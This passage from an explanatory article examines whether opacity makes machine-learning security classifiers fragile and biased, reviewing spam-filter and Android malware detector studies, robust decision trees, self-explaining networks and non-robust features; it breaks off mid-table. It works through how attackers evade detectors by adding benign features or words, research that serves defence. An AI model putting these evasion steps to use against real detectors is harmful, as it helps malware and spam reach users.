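# Explainability, adversarial sensitivity and bias in machine-learning models for security

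## Security classifiers and the argument that opacity makes them fail

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a file, message, app or network connection as malicious or benign. Antivirus software, spam filters and intrusion detection systems use these models alongside older methods that match each item against a list of known attacks. Unlike the older methods, a learned model can flag malware that no analyst has seen before. But attackers can often reverse a model's label with a small change to the input. Models also learn accidental patterns in their training data, which lead them to make more mistakes on some kinds of programs, traffic or people than on others. Many researchers argue that the models are fragile and biased because almost nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that explaining them is the remedy.

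### From labelled examples to alerts

Most classifiers work on a list of numbers, called features, that describe a document or an app. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four published security systems. One of them, Mimicus+, classifies PDF documents using 135 features, including the number of sections and fonts. Another, Drebin+, uses the permissions an Android app requests, the suspicious system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code.

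Designers train a classifier on labeled examples. For Mimicus+, these were 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign documents. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The designers then test the model on documents they held back from training. In use, the model computes a score for each new item and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.

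False alarms limit how widely such a system can be used, and test results tend to understate them. In the test by Warnecke and colleagues, half of the files were malicious. Mimicus+ caught 99.8% of the malicious documents, and 99.1% of the documents it flagged were malicious, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the harmless ones. In an office where one PDF in a thousand is malicious, the same error rates would produce about nine false alarms for every malicious file it caught. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, describes "alert fatigue" among the analysts who review alerts, some of whom are contractually required to review every one. An analyst who can see why the model raised an alert can dismiss a false one faster, and this accounts for much of the practical demand for explanations.

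### How readable the models are

The simplest kind of classifier is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Imagine a phishing filter with three features and a threshold of zero:

score = −4 + 1.5 × (number of misleading links) + 2 × (1 if the sender's domain is under a month old) − 3 × (1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book)

The constant −4 is the offset, the score of a message whose features are all zero. Anyone who can read the formula can predict whether the filter will block a message. For example, a message with two misleading links, from a new domain and an unknown sender, scores −4 + 3 + 2 = 1, and the filter blocks it.

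A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether a port number exceeds some value, with a verdict at the end of each branch. The tests along an input's path are the full reason for its verdict. A neural network has no such path. Mimicus+ has two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and each neuron adds up weighted inputs, applies a non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The network has roughly 67,000 weights for 135 features. No single weight measures a feature's effect on the verdict, because that effect depends on the values of the other features.

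Nadeem and colleagues count linear models and decision trees as readable, and neural networks and random forests (large collections of trees that vote) as opaque. They note, though, that a tree stays readable only while it is small, and that designers can make a readable model unreadable by replacing its feature names with integers. Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, trained a linear model (a logistic regression) on 8,867 features, each marking whether a particular sequence of six bytes occurs in a file. They could calculate from the heaviest weight for one malware family that the presence of that sequence multiplies the odds of the family by about 81, but the weight does not explain what the six bytes mean.

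### Adversarial examples, opacity and secrecy

Suppose the phisher sends the same message from a domain that is two years old. The score falls to −1 and the filter delivers it, although the links still lead to the same fake login page. The altered message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to alter the verdict without altering what matters about the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, gives the best-known cases from computer vision, such as doctored stop signs that a model classifies as speed limit signs.

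An attacker who alters a photograph wants people not to notice. Hardly anyone looks at raw network traffic, so changes to it need not be invisible, but they must leave the attack working. Malware must still run, and traffic must still obey the network protocol. According to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Apruzzese and colleagues argue for this reason that much network security research has borrowed unrealistic assumptions about attackers from computer vision.

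The smaller the deliberate change needed to flip a classifier's verdict, the higher its adversarial sensitivity and the lower its adversarial robustness. Both vary from input to input. One change flipped the verdict on the message above, but a message with four misleading links scores 4, and switching to an older domain only lowers that to 2, so it is still blocked.

A model is opaque when people, including its designers, cannot tell which properties of an input drive its verdict. The designers of a network like Mimicus+ can print all of its weights and still not know why it flagged a given invoice. Opacity differs from secrecy, which means keeping a model or its defences from outsiders. A mail provider that blocks messages by ten unpublished rules has a secret filter that its own staff understand, while a neural network that anyone can download can still be opaque.

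Security advice that may seem to concern opacity is often about secrecy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers in its *Machine learning principles* that publishing too much about a model's design and training data helps attackers. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), by researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, takes a harder line against relying on secrecy. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The paper argues that defences that depend on secrecy fail once an attacker learns of them, and that defenders should assume this will happen.

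### Attribution and substitute trees

If a model is not readable by itself, designers can compute an explanation after training, a post-hoc explanation. The commonest form is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to one verdict. For a linear model the contribution is the weight times the value, and the blocked phishing message comes out like this:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
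|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading links | 2 | 1.5 | +3 |
| New domain | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| Sender in address book | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5, the difference between the offset of −4 and the score of 1. They depend on the baseline, which in the table is an imaginary message whose features are all zero. If the baseline is instead an ordinary message from a known sender, which scores −7, the missing address-book entry contributes +3, because the message being scored doesn't get the deduction that the ordinary message gets. The model and its verdict are the same with either baseline.

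Other methods explain models that have no fixed weight per feature. Gradient-times-input multiplies a feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the score rises when only that feature increases slightly. On a linear model this again gives weight times value, but on other models the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If a score climbs to 1 with an app's first suspicious call and then stays flat, an app with two such calls has a gradient of zero, so the method attributes none of the score to the calls, even though they alone caused the alarm. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, so that feature i receives (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where f is the model's score. In the example, with a baseline of zero calls, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line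 and 0 on the second, so the calls receive 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score. SHAP needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout fairly among players. A feature's share is the average change in the score when it joins the others, over every order in which the features can join. If an alarm requires both a certain permission and a certain network address, each gets half. The number of orders grows too quickly with the number of features to try them all, so in practice SHAP switches off random sets of features, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted linear model to them.

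Attribution explains one verdict at a time. To describe a whole opaque model, designers can train a small decision tree to imitate it, using the model's verdicts as labels. Fidelity measures how closely the tree reproduces those verdicts, so a tree that agrees with the model on 95 inputs out of 100 has a fidelity of 95%. High fidelity does not make the model right, since a faithful tree also reproduces its mistakes. *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes Trustee, a tool of this kind for network models, which balances fidelity against the size of the tree and the stability of its branches. Network engineers can then compare the tree's rules with what they know about traffic.

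### The opacity argument

The case for explanation as a cure runs through four premises:

1. Accurate security classifiers are opaque.
2. Because nobody can inspect them, they come to rely on shortcuts unnoticed. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with malice.
3. That reliance makes verdicts flip under small changes and skews errors against some groups of people, programs or traffic.
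4. Explanations would reveal the fault and let designers remove it.

Writers on security seldom set out the whole chain. Most supply a link or two and leave the rest to the reader.

The first premise is widely accepted. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) describes an arms race with attackers that has led defenders to "complex, yet efficient, black-box AI models", and *Securing the AI Frontier* (2025) lists a trade-off between performance and explainability among the obstacles to transparency. The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. On recordings of botnet traffic, Nadeem and colleagues compared an opaque boosted ensemble of trees with a single decision tree of nine nodes. The ensemble reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malicious and benign traffic) of 86.4% and the small tree 83.6%. Both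 relied on the time at which a connection began, which is useless for classifying future traffic, so neither figure is good evidence of performance in service. Briguglio and Saad, who sorted malware into nine families, got 96.2% from logistic regression, 97.0% from a random forest and 94.2% from a neural network, though they tested the network on a different split of the data. The German review reports that trees and rule lists do better than complex models on tabular data in most cases, but that no interpretable model competes in vision or speech. The first premise is probably sound for classifiers that take in raw bytes or source code, but doubtful for the many that work from a table of features.

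Nadeem and colleagues support the second premise most clearly. They write that a black-box model might learn incorrect associations that give it "the illusion of being performant", and might have "fatal weaknesses" that an attacker can exploit. Willinger and colleagues complain that opaque models force network operators "to blindly trust these models", and say this is why operators are reluctant to use them at all.

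*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) links shortcuts to fragility. It examines why MalConv, an accurate neural network for detecting malware, is so easy to fool, and suggests that the network "may learn a spurious correlation" between the labels and the form of the file's header, depending on the training data. If a model relies on an incidental feature, an attacker can change its verdict by altering that feature without touching the malicious part. Bias is more often mentioned without this kind of explanation. *Through the Static* (2025), on malware detection from images of files, says that the lack of transparency has created demand for interpretability techniques to "mitigate bias", but does not elaborate.

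Warnecke and colleagues make the strongest case for the fourth premise because they applied explanation methods to four security systems they had rebuilt. In all four, the explanations revealed features that were irrelevant to security but contributed strongly to the verdicts. The researchers conclude that explanation methods "need to become an integral part of learning-based security systems", partly to remove such artefacts from the training data. Briguglio and Saad go further and expect that an interpretation can show a model to be robust, which is much more than finding a particular fault.

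### Cause or concealment

The argument depends on what "because" means in the second premise. It could express a causal claim, that opacity itself makes models rely on shortcuts and so produces fragility and bias, or a concealment claim, that opacity only keeps people from noticing these faults. Even if opacity only conceals faults, it could loosely be blamed for those in deployed systems, just as broken smoke alarms can lead to more houses burning down without starting any fires.

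If opacity causes a model's faults, replacing the model with a readable one should remove some of them, even with the same data and features. If opacity only hides the faults, they come from something else, such as the training data or the large number of possible inputs, and explaining the model can help find them but does not fix them.

Security agencies mostly write as though opacity conceals weaknesses rather than causing them. The German review traces adversarial examples to the size of the input space and to decision boundaries that training can only approximate. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits has 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs, nearly all of which play no part in training. The review treats opacity separately, as the reason people can detect attacks only from a model's wrong behaviour and not by examining the model. In its account, opacity "aggravates" the weakness but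 does not create it. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, matches vulnerabilities to threats and lists lack of explainability under failures and malfunctions. Under evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial examples, it lists a lack of training on such attacks and too much available information about the model, the second of which is a failure of secrecy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* (2022), a data scientist at the NCSC says that software security depends on understanding how a component works, which is hard with machine learning, so vulnerabilities can be missed. On bias, Choraś, Pawlicki and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning*, list lack of security, of fairness and of explainability as separate obstacles and trace unfairness mainly to the data.

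Evidence for the concealment claim would have to show that people can use explanations to find faults that ordinary testing missed. To support the full remedy in premise 4, it would also have to show that the repaired model does better on new data and against new attacks. The discoveries of Warnecke and colleagues partly meet the first requirement. There is little evidence about what people do with explanations. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the literature they reviewed, with a median of eight participants. Only 22.3% of that literature offered help to designers, who are in a position to fix a model.

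Testing whether opacity causes the failures requires a different experiment, one that compares models on the same task, data and features that differ in readability and as little else as possible. This is hard to arrange because opaque models are usually also bigger. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier work in which robustness depends on a model's complexity and number of features, so a large opaque model may break easily because of its size. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the relationship between explainability and robustness. Nadeem and colleagues mention early evidence that robust models may be easier to interpret, while Vassilev, in slides from 2025, says that no system can maximise both explainability and adversarial robustness.

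The claim that opacity causes fragility predicts that a model people can read from end to end should be hard to fool. The three-feature phishing filter is fully readable, yet changing the domain was enough to get past it. A toy example can't settle the question, but researchers have also fooled readable detectors trained on real malware.

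## Transparent classifiers that are easy to fool

### Spam filters with weights anyone can read

Researchers were fooling readable classifiers years before they attacked neural networks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and weights the word by the logarithm of the ratio. A word ten times as common in spam adds ln 10, about 2.3, to a message's score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The filter is therefore a linear model, and its weights show exactly why it blocked a message.

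Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows the filter's weights. The spammer makes the cheapest set of changes that brings a message under the threshold, or gives up if the changes cost more than the message is worth. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, at most 20 per message. The test set had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages and all 481 once the spammer had added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

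A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compared a naive Bayes filter with a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give one weight to each of about 290,000 features, so they are equally readable and differ only in how training sets the weights. When each filter's threshold was set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

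The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool when the attacker could send it test messages. Nine well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes, although finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages on average. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the filters' weights. They scaled both filters so that words with a total weight of −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. On that scale, the most negative single weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. An attacker who guessed at good words without feedback needed 149 words against maximum entropy and 112 against naive Bayes, so large negative weights help an attacker most when the attacker can find out which words have them.

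### Drebin

The same arithmetic applies to malware. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presented a detector that runs on an Android phone. Its features are also used in Drebin+, the system that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt. Drebin inspects an app's code and its manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components, without running the app. It records whether each feature is present or absent, across eight kinds of feature. The apps in the study contained about 545,000 different features, but each app had only a small fraction of them.

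Drebin learns its weights with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between malicious and benign examples. An app's score is the sum of the weights of its features. To explain an alert, Drebin inserts the app's features with the largest weights into ready-made sentences, such as one saying that the app requests permission to send text messages. In tests on 123,453 apps from various markets and 5,560 malware samples, Drebin detected 94% of the malware and raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps.

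Drebin's explanations need no fidelity test, because the weights they show are the ones the model adds up to get its score. The model has 545,000 weights, too many to read, but the few that apply to a given app account for its whole verdict. This makes Drebin about as transparent as a detector of its size can be.

Suppose a detector of this kind has an offset of −1 and flags any app that scores 0 or more. An app contains three malicious features with weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. It scores 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 2.0, so the detector flags it. The app's author adds two features that were common among harmless apps in the training data, with weights of −1.2 and −0.9. The score drops to −0.1 and the app gets through, still containing all three malicious features. Adding features suits an attacker better than removing them. Malware that makes money from premium text messages needs permission to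 send them, but it still works if it contains features it doesn't use.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, measured how easily Drebin can be fooled on real apps. They trained it on 30,000 apps at a time, tested it on the rest of a collection of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, and averaged the results over ten runs. When they simulated an attacker who knew every weight, changing two features per app cut Drebin's detection rate to 60%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Changes not aimed at Drebin did much less harm, and detection never fell below 90% when they ran malware through a commercial tool that scrambles code to hinder reverse engineering.

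The simulated attack added all five of the features it altered most often, and none of them occurs in more than 3.5% of malware. Drebin's weights made features that happened to be rare in its malware samples count as strong evidence that an app was harmless. This looks very much like a shortcut, and the model learned it even though every weight was open to inspection.

### Capping the weights

Heavy weights are what make the attack cheap, so Demontis and colleagues limited them. If an attacker changes K features, the score can fall by no more than the K largest weights added together. The average fall per change is therefore never more than the largest weight in the model:

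(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (1/K) × (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) ≤ max |wⱼ|

Here f is the score, x is the original app, x′ is the altered app, and w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the weights in order of size. An attacker has to change more features when the largest weight is smaller.

Suppose that no weight in the invented example may exceed 0.25 in absolute value. An app now needs twelve malicious features at that limit to reach the same score of 2.0, since 12 × 0.25 − 1 = 2.0. Each feature the attacker adds can lower the score by at most 0.25. Eight additions bring it to exactly 0, which the detector still flags, so the attacker needs a ninth.

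| | Free weights | Weights capped at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious features | 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 | twelve of 0.25 |
| Score before the attack | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Added features needed | 2 | 9 |
| Score after the attack | −0.1 | −0.25 |

Sec-SVM, the detector that Demontis and colleagues built on this idea, chooses its weights w and offset b to minimise

½ Σₖ wₖ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), with lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit for every feature k.

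The label yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one. The first sum penalises large weights, and the second penalises every app that is on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side with less than the required margin. The constant C sets the balance between the two. Drebin's SVM minimises the same expression without the limits on the weights. When a feature's weight reaches its limit, training gives more weight to features that an ordinary SVM would almost ignore.

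An attacker had to change fifteen features to lower Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, more than seven times as many as for Drebin. Sec-SVM's largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with 2.5 in Drebin. With no attack, it caught slightly less malware than Drebin.

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested Sec-SVM on the same collection and on about 130,000 newer apps, typically with a cap of 0.25. Their simulated attacker could only add features and needed more than 20 additions on average to fool it. Without an attack, its detection was again slightly lower than that of the other models. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), which reports a separate implementation, also found lower detection and attributes it partly to the defence and partly to minor difficulties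 in training. All three studies therefore found some loss of detection, though it was small in the two that introduced and retested the method.

Drebin and Sec-SVM are equally readable, since each is a list of weights and an offset, and the same explanation method is exact for both. Sec-SVM is more robust because it spreads its weight over more features, which if anything makes its verdicts more tedious to explain. Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity, in which a model that relies on a few features is easy to describe but also easy to evade. For one piece of malware that Melis and colleagues examined, Sec-SVM's ten largest contributions each made up about 3.5% of the total, so together they covered only about a third of the evidence.

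The study by Melis and colleagues, which also relates the evenness of a model's attributions to its robustness, comes close to the experiment needed to test the causal claim. It compares five models on the same apps and features. Four are linear, including Drebin's SVM and Sec-SVM, and the fifth is a nonlinear SVM with no fixed weight per feature. Sec-SVM was particularly robust compared with the nonlinear model and the other three linear ones, so being linear was evidently not enough to make a detector hard to fool.

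These results show that a transparent model can also be fragile. They include no neural networks, so they leave open whether opacity makes those more fragile. Demontis and colleagues attribute the weakness to the choice of features. When the simulated attacker changed many features, the malware came to look almost the same as harmless apps in every feature that Drebin records, and they conclude that no learning method could then separate the two. An attacker who can freely alter whatever a detector measures will eventually get past it, whether or not the model is transparent.

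### Decision trees

Decision trees have no weights to spread, but a small deliberate change to the input can fool them too. Experiments in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that both single trees and large ensembles of them were easy to fool. The paper notes that people might expect trees to be more robust than neural networks because trees are sometimes interpretable and their output changes in steps.

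They illustrate the reason with ten data points, two features and decision trees with a single split. Splitting on the second feature classifies eight points correctly, but every point lies so close to the dividing line that a small shift can carry it across. An attacker can therefore reduce the accuracy to zero. Splitting on the first feature classifies only seven points correctly, but shifts of the same size change none of those seven results. Both trees are easy to understand. Ordinary training selects the fragile one because it considers only how well a split sorts the training examples, not how far they lie from the threshold.

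Chen and colleagues changed the criterion for choosing splits. Suppose an attacker can move a feature by up to ε and a split has its threshold at η. Training examples with values between η − ε and η + ε could then end up on either side. The new method scores each split as if the attacker had placed these examples in the most damaging way, and picks the split with the best worst-case score. Checking every placement would take exponential time, so the method approximates the worst case.

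Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, developed a faster version called GROOT. Users can specify how far an attacker can move each feature, which matters in security because some properties of a file are much easier to change than others. They can also adjust the balance between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness to attackers. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), an earlier method, TREANT, allowed more flexible descriptions of the attacker but took longer to train. All these methods produce ordinary trees that are as easy to read as before. As with Sec-SVM, the robustness comes from changing the training objective.

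A small tree is also vulnerable because each path from the top to a verdict tests no more features than the tree has levels. If an attacker can freely set the features on at least one path that ends in "benign", evading a four-level tree never requires more than four changes. Nadeem and colleagues pointed out that a tree stays readable only while it is small, so keeping it readable also limits the number of features an attacker has to alter. Real attackers can't set every feature freely, and a tree that tests only properties malware can't do without would be harder to evade than this bound suggests. But as in linear models, relying on more features tends to make a detector more robust and its verdicts longer to explain.

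### Networks that explain themselves

Some designers build the explanation into a neural network instead of computing it afterwards. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) does this with XSEC, a network for tabular data. During training, XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, such as typical patterns of a phishing page, and a mask for each prototype that selects a small set of features. To classify a web page, it applies each mask and passes the selected features through an encoder network, which turns them into a list of numbers. It then scores how similar that list is to the mask's prototype. The class probabilities depend only on these scores. To explain a classification, XSEC adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes, each multiplied by its score, so features in several well-matched masks rank highest.

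XSEC is therefore less transparent than Drebin. The masks show which features it used, but the encoder is still a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why a certain combination of values lands near a phishing prototype. XSEC's average accuracy over five security tasks was 97.3%. The design reduced performance most in phishing detection, where XSEC classified 93.9% of pages correctly, compared with 96.1% for an ordinary neural network, and wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate pages, compared with 3.8%.

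The researchers also used the phishing data to test robustness, comparing XSEC with ProtoPNet, an older self-explaining network designed for images, which they had adapted to tabular data. One attack changed the features in a single step, and a stronger one refined its changes over several steps. The budget limits how far an attack may alter the features, which the researchers had rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 each. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the verdict.

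| Attack | Budget | XSEC | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.01 | 5.75% | 6.55% |
| Single step | 0.1 | 14.45% | 28.35% |
| Single step | 0.3 | 46.95% | 41.45% |
| Several steps | 0.01 | 5.75% | 6.80% |
| Several steps | 0.1 | 14.70% | 38.15% |
| Several steps | 0.3 | 52.15% | 84.15% |

At the largest budget, the stronger attack succeeded about half the time against XSEC and five times out of six against ProtoPNet, which shows that networks with built-in explanations can be fooled. The table has no ordinary opaque network for comparison, so it can't show whether building in explanations affects robustness. The attacks also altered feature values directly, and some of the altered inputs may not correspond to any phishing page that a criminal could put online.

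Both networks produce explanations of their own decisions, so that property can't account for the difference between them. One plausible cause is a Lipschitz constraint on XSEC's encoder, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Shreekumar and colleagues added it so that small changes to the input would not produce very different explanations. Sec-SVM's cap similarly limits the effect of each change on a linear model. The researchers removed several parts of the training objective one by one, but those tests concerned the quality of the explanations. That the constraint makes XSEC robust is therefore a reasonable guess that nobody has tested.

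### Whether readable models are easier to repair

Supporters of the opacity argument can accept all of this and still reply that designers can find and fix the weaknesses of a readable model. For example, Drebin's weights showed that it relied heavily on a few features, and Sec-SVM added one constraint that forced attackers to change many more. The constraint also guarantees a minimum number of changes. If no weight is larger than c, an attacker has to change at least s/c features to reduce a score of s to zero. No calculation this simple gives such a guarantee for an ordinary neural network.

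Dalvi and colleagues also took advantage of their model's simplicity. Because a naive Bayes score is a sum, they could calculate the spammer's best response to the filter and then build a new filter that accounts for it. For each message, the new filter checks whether a spammer could have produced it by altering a spam message. It missed 93 of the 481 altered spam messages, about as many as the original filter had missed when nobody was attacking it, and blocked no legitimate mail. But the method assumes that each side knows everything relevant about the other, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that spammers had just used became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and a round later the same words counted as innocent again.

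The repair that worked best for Lowd and Meek was to retrain their filters on extra copies of spam containing the added words, which does not require anyone to read the filters' weights. Before retraining, the most effective added words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter and by 87% for naive Bayes. Afterwards both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. Designers of neural networks use the same remedy, called adversarial training, in which they train a model on adversarial examples with correct labels. The repair is not permanent, and Lowd and Meek assume, and say they hope, that designers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

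To correct the fault they had seen in the weights, they also retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words to fool it, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected an even heavier penalty to reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail.

The reply is partly right, because readability makes it easier to find a weakness and to prove how much a repair achieves. But the repairs either limit the effect of each change or train the model on attacks, and designers can do both to an opaque network.

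Even when a fault is readable, someone has to recognise it as a fault. In the network traffic that Shreekumar and colleagues used, most harmless connections had a minimum "time to live" of 31, and many malicious ones had a higher value, such as 254. Time to live is a counter that the sending machine sets in each packet and that every router on the way lowers by one, so it reflects the machine's settings and the length of the route. XSEC's explanations ranked it among the three most important features for both a harmless and a malicious connection. Shreekumar and colleagues count this in XSEC's favour because the feature separates the two classes in that data, although they add that it is not a sign of malicious traffic in general. They then describe two errors in which XSEC passed a malicious connection with a value of 31 and flagged a harmless one with 254. In both cases the explanation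 pointed to the counter, and the researchers present such explanations as a way for analysts to diagnose mistakes. They do not go on to train a version of XSEC without this feature.

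## Why neural networks are both hard to read and easy to fool

The detectors in the last section were readable and still easy to fool, so opacity cannot be the only source of fragility. In neural networks, though, opacity and fragility may share a cause, a possibility that neither the causal claim nor the concealment claim covers. If they do, explaining a network would leave it just as fragile, but removing the shared cause would make it both easier to read and harder to fool. Researchers have proposed two candidates. One is that training data contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. The other is that networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons.

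### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Training rewards accuracy, and a classifier gains accuracy from any pattern that goes with the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built an account of adversarial examples on this point. They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

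E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary data, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose a faint texture in photographs agrees with the label by 0.3 on average, and an imperceptible change to the pixels can shift that value by 0.5 in either direction. An attack can then lower the average to −0.2, so the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't consider whether a feature withstands such changes, so a network will use the texture as readily as the shape of an ear.

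Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks do this by training one on images that looked mislabelled to people. For example, they computed a small change to a picture of a dog that made a standard network classify it as a cat, then labelled the altered picture "cat". They trained a new network entirely on such pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. If the changes had been noise that happened to fool the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them.

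They made two versions of the set. In one, they chose each new label at random, so what a person could see in a picture gave almost no information about its label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. The table gives accuracy on the original test images for CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and for a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection.

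| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that had learned the visible content under the fixed rule would score close to zero, because it would call real dogs cats. The network got 43.7% right, so the invisible changes must have carried information that also holds for real cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the random version is less clean, because Gabriel Goh showed that traces of robust features can account for a little of its accuracy. That objection doesn't apply to the fixed rule, under which robust features lead to wrong answers.

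Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. The new pictures therefore contained mostly features that a robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate on both normal and attacked images. When the researchers used an ordinary network to build the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate on normal images but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training therefore need not produce a fragile network if the data contain few non-robust features.

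This would also explain opacity. The patterns that an attacker can reverse are the ones people can't interpret, so a full account of the network's verdict would look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a model relies on these patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That is a problem for the fourth premise of the opacity argument, because an explanation simple enough for an analyst to use would have to leave out part of what drives the verdict. Ilyas and colleagues propose training models with built-in human judgements about which changes should matter.

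Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing examples by Preetum Nakkiran that use no non-robust features and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning irregular blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in any general sense, since a network should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone.

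Some of these patterns may also be less strange than they look. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many non-robust features respond to small fragments of patterns that robust features also capture, so they make sense once someone sees the larger pattern. The paper distinguishes these from dataset artefacts unrelated to any robust feature. Only the artefacts are shortcuts in the strict sense, liable to fail on data from another source. The other non-robust features can keep predicting correctly until someone attacks them.

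### Readable gradients

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, and it also changes what people see when they inspect the network. An image classifier's gradient has a value for every pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues observed that these pictures look more meaningful when the network is robust, and Ilyas and colleagues later offered an explanation in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

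In one model of classification, the examples of each class form a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same spread but opposite averages. If the coordinates vary independently, the most accurate classifier is linear and weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance. Suppose coordinate A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1, and coordinate B averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.01. The weights are then 1 for A and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for B. B gets the larger weight because it varies so little that even a small difference between the classes is reliable, but a small deliberate change to B can erase that difference.

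Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the variances were larger than they are, and the smallest variances increase by the largest factor. If it assumes variances of 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B, both weights are about 0.67.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 1 | 0.67 |
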